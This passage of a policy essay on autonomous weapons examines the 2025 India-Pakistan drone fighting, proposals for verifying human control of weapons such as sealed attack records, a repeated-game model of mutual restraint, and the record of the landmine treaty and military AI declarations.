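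Leys suggests that autonomous weapons could offer more such ways out, since a government could describe an attack as a malfunction and its rival could accept the explanation. Such an explanation worked in 2022 because the missile had done little damage and people had time to assess it. It would be less convincing after many deaths, and would lose its value if governments began using it for deliberate attacks.

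#### Pakistan's proposal

Pakistan proposed a Strategic Restraint Regime in October 1998, a few months after it and India had tested nuclear weapons. The proposal linked restraint in nuclear weapons and missiles, a balance of conventional forces, and settlement of disputes, above all Kashmir. Pakistan has repeated the offer many times since.

India rejected the proposal. India has a much larger economy and army than Pakistan, so a conventional balance would have required more of India. It also needs forces to face China, which the proposal did not cover. India objected to linking arms limits to Kashmir while, in its view, Pakistan was supporting militants there.

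Pakistan argued that conventional and nuclear restraint depend on each other. A weaker state that fears a quick conventional defeat has a reason to threaten early nuclear use, and Pakistan has never adopted a no-first-use policy. The argument is reasonable on stability grounds, but it also favours Pakistan. The proposal required less on militant groups, the immediate cause of most of the crises since 2001.

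#### The drones of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The fighting that followed was the first between the two countries in which both used large numbers of drones:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan shot down some Indian fighters, though the two sides dispute the number. |
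| 8 May | India attacked air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. Pakistan said that it had brought down 25 Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions. |
| Night of 8–9 May | India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places. Pakistan denied attacking. |
| 10 May | India struck Pakistani air bases with missiles, Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and the two countries agreed a ceasefire that afternoon. |

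One reading is that the drones helped to contain the fighting. For two days, each side could retaliate without sending pilots across the border, so neither had to respond to dead or captured aircrew from those attacks. Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding rungs to the escalation ladder, which means a government has more choices between doing nothing and bombing an air base.

But the drones did not stop the two sides from attacking air bases. They may even have helped, because strikes on radars weaken the defences that protect such targets, and Indian officials thought that Pakistan's drones were probing India's defences. Without the drones, the two governments might have stopped after the first night or used missiles sooner, and it is impossible to tell which from a single crisis.

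On 12 May Prime Minister Narendra Modi declared that India would answer any future terrorist attack on its own terms and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". This is another form of Schelling's commitment. A leader who makes such a promise in public will find it harder to hold back next time, even though every weapon remains under human control.

#### Their positions on autonomous weapons

In 2013 Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 it proposed a binding international instrument to the GGE. It has long argued that these weapons would make governments more willing to go to war, damage regional stability, and raise legal and ethical problems.

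India chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018 but considers a binding treaty premature and existing humanitarian law adequate. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It was not among the five that opposed the resolution of October 2026, although that may reflect the resolution's wording more than a change in India's position.

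Pakistan's support for a ban and India's opposition each suit the country's own interests. A ban would limit India's ability to turn its larger technology industry into a military advantage, just as the Strategic Restraint Regime would have limited its larger army. Neither would bind China unless China agreed to it, which gives India the same reason to refuse both. Pakistan has bought armed drones from China and Turkey and has loitering munitions of its own. A state may want a ban and still arm itself until its rival accepts one, but these weapons give India a reason to doubt how much Pakistan would give up.

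#### Uncrewed but not necessarily autonomous

The events of May 2025 show that two nuclear-armed states can attack each other with hundreds of uncrewed aircraft and still stop within days, and that losing many drones need not produce a separate demand for revenge. Both findings are consistent with Lin-Greenberg's experiments, in which the players had far less at stake than these governments did.

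The drone attacks provide little evidence about autonomy. A Harop can home in on a radar by itself, but an operator can also steer it by video, and neither government has published records of how India used it. Even if the Harops did home in by themselves, the Geneva description would not cover an attack on a particular radar that Indian planners had already identified. Many of the other drones probably had a remote pilot or followed a programmed route.

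The crisis also did not test the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe. Hours passed between the main waves of attack, long enough for ministers to meet and for foreign governments to call both capitals. There are no reports of fighting set off by the two sides' software reacting to each other. If India and Pakistan had allowed their air defences and drones to respond to each other automatically, leaders might have had to agree a ceasefire without knowing what their own weapons would do in the next few minutes.

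## Whether restraint can be verified and made mutual

The wreckage of the Harops that Pakistan said it shot down in May 2025 may not reveal whether operators were steering them. Any agreement on human control would be hard to verify for the same reason. A government that keeps people in control gives up some speed and resistance to jamming, and it is unlikely to continue if it suspects that its rival isn't doing the same. It needs either a way to check whether its rival keeps people in control or a reason to hold back without checking.

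### Why inspecting the weapon proves little

Inspectors looking for a secret nuclear programme can search for large, unusual equipment, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but autonomy is mostly code. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be just a setting on an otherwise remote-controlled drone, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

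Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that inspecting a weapon's code would fail as a method of verification, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and a state could load a different program soon after the inspectors left. He quotes a US government commission that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended looking for ways to verify it.

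*AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests a narrower inspection. Inspectors would look for AI chips and trace which parts of the weapon they control, and could ignore the rest. They could also record a hash of the approved code, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if even one character of the code does. On a later visit, they would compute the hash again and check that it matches.

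The comparison shows only which program is on the weapon during an inspection, so a state could swap programs between visits. Tamper-proofing would make this harder, but the state would have the hardware to itself for most of the year. Wartime updates are a more ordinary problem, because an army whose enemy keeps changing its jamming has to change its drones' software too, and every legitimate update would make the comparison fail.

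### Visible features and behaviour

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see a gun, a bomb bay or the attachment points under a wing. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 and will not give them up soon.

Some smaller features of a captured drone can still help show whether it operated alone. Kallenborn argues that an inability to receive commands is strong evidence that it did, and that the absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that it could not. The first test would fail for a drone on a fibre-optic cable, which may have no radio receiver even though a pilot is flying it. The second would fail for the Harpy, which was finding radars by itself in the 1990s without one. Neither test would distinguish a Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle chosen by its pilot from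 one that chooses the vehicle itself, because both drones need a receiver and a capable processor.

Drones' behaviour can also indicate whether people are controlling them. If 300 drones change course together within a second of a radar switching on, 300 pilots are unlikely to be flying them, and a programmed route would not explain the reaction. Investigators can also recover flight logs and video from wreckage, unless the drone has encrypted or destroyed them. Such evidence could support an accusation, but a government could usually deny it, as the unresolved argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya suggests.

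### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a different approach. A state would not have to prove that its weapons are unable to attack alone. It would have to show afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fired.
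2. A device at the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. The console sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. Later, the organisation can ask for the record of a particular attack. If the state has altered it, the hash will not match.

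An enemy who stole the codes would learn nothing about the attack. Altmann expects the organisation to wait some months before requesting a record, though probably not much longer than a year. He thinks the cost would be negligible, since armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

A small random sample of records could reveal violations. If 1 per cent of a state's recorded attacks lacked a human order, an inspector who checked 300 records at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But a state that wanted to cheat would use drones without glass boxes. Inspectors would then have to learn of an attack from wreckage or witnesses, and notice that no code existed for it.

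Weapons that destroy themselves on impact are a more serious problem. Altmann proposes that, just before impact, the weapon send its data to the control station, which would compute and store both codes. This removes the main safeguard, a second record on a separate machine. The exception might have been minor in 2013, but Ukraine and Russia have since built more than a million drones each, by Kallenborn's account, and many of these explode on their targets.

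A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the console sealed it, but not that the video was genuine or that the operator understood the target. An officer who approved every target after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, would still produce records that pass this check. However, the times in those records would show how short the reviews were, which no inspection of the weapon could do.

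The scheme also assumes a treaty that requires a human order for every attack, except by some close-in defences. Most governments in the Geneva talks want to permit more autonomy than that. The method might still be useful to them if the glass box sealed the limits a commander set before launch, so an inspector could later check whether the weapon kept to them.

In peacetime there are no attacks to record, so a state could secretly prepare an autonomous mode and switch it on when a war began. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. Their paper *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* concludes that no party should find the risk of cheating worth its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This is plausible for swarms meant to sink warships, but much less so for a small drone that finds lorries, which an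 army can test in a few fields. The benefits also look less hypothetical now that jamming cuts so many radio links in Ukraine.

Altmann accepts that researchers still need to systematically study methods of cheating. He considers a lack of political will the main obstacle, and he is probably right, because a government that refuses to promise human control has no reason to install equipment that would prove it.

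### Rules for encounters between uncrewed forces

Rivals could also agree on how their machines should behave near each other, whatever software they run. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships would avoid dangerous manoeuvres, refrain from mock attacks on each other, and signal their intentions. Their naval officers met every year to review complaints. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

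Such an agreement might set a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels, require them to display a signal when operating unsupervised, and set up a direct line for reporting malfunctions. The distance rule would be easy to verify, because radar can measure a 500-metre gap whether a person or a program is steering. It would also address the danger Altmann and Sauer described, in which two swarms are stationed so close together that neither side can wait before acting.

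The signal would be less useful because nobody could confirm that it was true. An enemy who knew that a vessel always turned away at 500 metres could also use the rule to herd it. The 1972 agreement had the support of captains whose own lives were at risk in a collision, but governments may take less care when only a machine is at risk.

No such agreement on autonomous systems exists between the major powers. The nearest text, *Pathways to Action*, is the outcome document of a summit in Spain. It only invites states to undertake voluntary confidence-building measures, including "considering crisis-communication arrangements" (REAIM, 2026).

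### Restraint that depends on the rival

A government that cannot verify what its rival does may announce that its own restraint is conditional. American officials came close to doing so in 2016. In March, Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, said, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." According to the NZ Herald, he made an exception for tasks faster than human reactions, such as electronic warfare, and warned that other countries might be less careful. He thought authoritarian governments might like autonomous weapons because such weapons leave fewer people with the power to act.

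Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said in August that he had watched an Israeli tank automatically turn its turret towards incoming fire and then wait for a person to shoot. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said. He thought others would do it and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't".

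Senior Army officials disagreed the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's under secretary, said the Army would not compromise on protecting civilians, even though its enemies had different values. A Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had not suggested any change of policy. The following year Work repeated that the United States would not design weapons that decide which target to hit. He could imagine a more general AI making such decisions, but said the Pentagon did not want to pursue it "at this time", according to Breaking Defense (2017).

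Conditional restraint might persuade China or Russia to hold back if either believed that the United States would otherwise build better versions of the same weapons. But the condition has to be clear. Kendall, the Pentagon's own buyer, wondered whether a missile seeker that searches a few hundred square metres and attacks the first armoured vehicle it recognises is under meaningful human control. If he was unsure, a rival could hardly know which of its projects would end American restraint.

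The condition also depends on knowing what the rival has done. A government that cannot find out will prepare for what it fears, and the rival will then take those preparations as proof that its own fears were justified.

### A repeated game

A simple game shows how much the speed of detection matters. Two governments choose each year whether to keep their weapons under human control ("restrain") or let them attack without it ("delegate"). The numbers are illustrative and measure how well each government does.

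| | Rival restrains | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 3 for each | 0 for the government, 4 for the rival |
| **Government delegates** | 4 for the government, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they played it once, each would delegate, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. Both would then get 1 when they could have had 3.

Playing every year changes the result, because a government can punish cheating. Suppose each restrains until it sees the other delegate, and then delegates forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives next year. A government that always restrains receives 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats receives 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

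**3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/3**

Almost any government could meet that condition, because cheating would be worthwhile only to a government that valued next year's benefits at less than a third of this year's.

If the rival needs five years to notice, the cheat collects 4 five times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes

**3 ≥ 4(1 − δ<sup>5</sup>) + δ<sup>5</sup>, or δ<sup>5</sup> ≥ 1/3**

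which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.80. That is a much harder test, since the discount factor has to include the chance that the game ends. A government may value next year at 95 per cent of this year but see a 20 per cent chance that war will settle the rivalry first. Its discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. It would restrain if its rival could catch it within a year, but not if that took five. The sealed records would roughly meet the one-year standard, if the governments released them on Altmann's schedule and did not hold them back until the war was over.

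The game assumes that the two governments have the same payoffs and know them, that they can recognise delegation when they see it, and that neither ever makes a false accusation. It also assumes that a government cannot win a war outright by delegating for one year while the other does not, because no punishment would follow such a win.

The assumption about false accusations matters most, because the evidence is likely to be poor. With a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, restraint would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. A milder punishment, in which both sides delegate for one year and then return to restraint, would be safer. A false accusation would then interrupt restraint for a year instead of ending it, and a government with a discount factor of at least 1/2 would still gain nothing by cheating, provided its rival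 detected the cheating within a year.

The payoff of 4 for delegating alone is also open to doubt. Weapons that attack alone might hit friendly troops, or lead allies to close their bases, as Senator Gallego warned. If delegating alone brings less than the 3 from mutual restraint, nobody gains by cheating on a rival who restrains, and mutual restraint can hold without punishment. Mutual delegation remains possible too, because a government that restrains alone still gets 0. Each government's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If delegating alone is worth 2, for example, a government does better to restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Verification would still help, but mainly by reassuring governments that have no wish to cheat.

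### Blinding lasers and landmines

Two existing bans give some idea of which situation is more common. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers contains no compliance measures, yet Gubrud and Altmann count it among the rules that states regularly respect. This is encouraging, but armies gave up little, because few depended on such weapons and they kept their other lasers. In the game's terms, cheating was probably worth less than 3. Cheating would also have left evidence, since army doctors would notice a series of soldiers with the same eye injury.

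Anti-personnel landmines were different because armies had used them for generations and thought them useful. The 1997 treaty requires its parties to report on their stocks, pass national laws against violations and answer questions about suspected breaches. Campaigners check compliance independently in an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the latest edition records that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all.

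The ban also influenced some governments that never joined and were not bound by it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States stopped producing new antipersonnel mines, transferred none except to Ukraine in 2024, and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002.

Five of Russia's neighbours then left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, and the demining charity MAG gave the dates as 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by Poland's Ministry of National Defence, the ministers said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" against the threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine could not withdraw because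 it is at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

The United States also changed its policy on 2 December 2025, when Hegseth rescinded the Biden administration's 2022 limits on mines and let commanders decide where to use those that deactivate themselves after a time.

Better verification would not have prevented the withdrawals. The five countries left because Russia, which had never joined, was openly using mines on a large scale, and they did not accuse another party of hiding mines. Even so, the treaty held for longer than expected from the repeated game. Finland and Poland joined in 2012 knowing that Russia had not, and stayed for years after Russia began using mines in Ukraine in 2014. They gave up restraint when they came to fear being invaded themselves.

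Most members have stayed in the mine ban treaty, which still binds 162 countries, including three that joined recently, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). *Landmine Monitor* found new mine use by the forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and only Ukraine is a party to the treaty. Members use mines less partly because governments that want to use them do not join, so the figures overstate the treaty's effect.

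An autonomous weapons treaty would be harder to verify than the landmine treaty, and countries could abandon it faster. A mine in the ground is evidence that someone laid it, but the crater left by an autonomous drone looks the same as one left by a piloted drone. A country that leaves the landmine treaty must give six months' notice and may then have to build a factory to make mines, which gives its rivals time to respond. A country that left a treaty on autonomy might only have to change the software on drones it already had.

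### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have so far avoided these problems by making promises that outsiders cannot check. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 lists ten measures, including legal reviews, rigorous testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It covers all military AI, from weapons to payroll software, and creates no legal obligations.

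Under the declaration, states should make the development of their systems auditable, but only by their own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks (2023), both US defence officials, explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration does not require states to let outsiders understand or audit anything. Endorsing states do promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each state decides what is appropriate.

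Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that the number of endorsing states rose from 32 at the start of November 2023 to 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024, where they planned three working groups. China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were missing, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped in 2025, after the change of administration in Washington.

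The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are open to companies and researchers as well as governments. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, compares their results:

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
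| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

China refused the Seoul text mainly because of its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration at once. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 endorsing countries, including Britain, France, Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan.

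The Spanish document is the most practical of the three, which may have reduced its support. It invites states to keep audit trails, report incidents and hold investigations that could use digital forensics. Verification could draw on these records, but each state would keep them to itself. States may share information on their policies and oversight "where consistent with national security". The document leaves out three of the five main recommendations of the expert commission that advised the summits, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue.

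Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at the summit that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves more tightly than their adversaries. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, according to delegates who spoke to Reuters, tension between the United States and Europe also made countries reluctant to sign anything. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that states hesitate to endorse principles that the great powers might oppose. Not signing is therefore weak evidence that a government plans to delegate more to machines.

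### The value of a promise that nobody can check

Supporters of such promises can point out that much of a norm's effect occurs inside a government. Once a defence ministry has endorsed a rule, its lawyers can cite it, its programme managers have a reason to design for it, and an officer who objects to a weapon can appeal to the minister's commitment. American restraint on landmines lasted through several administrations without inspectors.

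Cheating can still be exposed when a rule has no formal verification, because soldiers talk, drones crash and companies leak documents. In the repeated game, a 6 per cent chance of exposure each year would be enough to remove a government's reason to cheat, if its discount factor were 0.9 and exposure brought permanent retaliation. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a declared commitment to forgo fully autonomous weapons could set a norm and slow an arms race while states work out more detailed rules.

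The counterargument is that these forces are much stronger in some countries than in others. A free press, independent courts and a legislature that demands reports make secret delegation risky for a democracy. A government without them could sign the same promise and break it with very little chance of exposure. Kendall expected rivals to be "much more ruthless" with the same technology. If he was right, an unverified norm would restrain the governments that least need restraining and leave them with the outcome scored zero in the table.

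The record supports part of this argument, since Russia has joined neither the Political Declaration nor the landmine treaty. But the argument depends on scruple being a fixed trait of certain countries, and the last two years have shown that it isn't. Five democracies left the landmine treaty, and the United States abandoned a declaration it had written. Fear of a particular enemy, or an election, changed what these governments were willing to promise.

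How well an unverified promise holds probably depends more on the weapon than on the government's character. No leader gains much by letting a computer order a nuclear launch, so pledges against it could survive with little checking. A drone that can finish its attack after the enemy jams its link is far more tempting. An army losing vehicles to such drones every day will find it very hard to keep a promise not to use them, especially if it cannot tell whether the other side is keeping the same promise.
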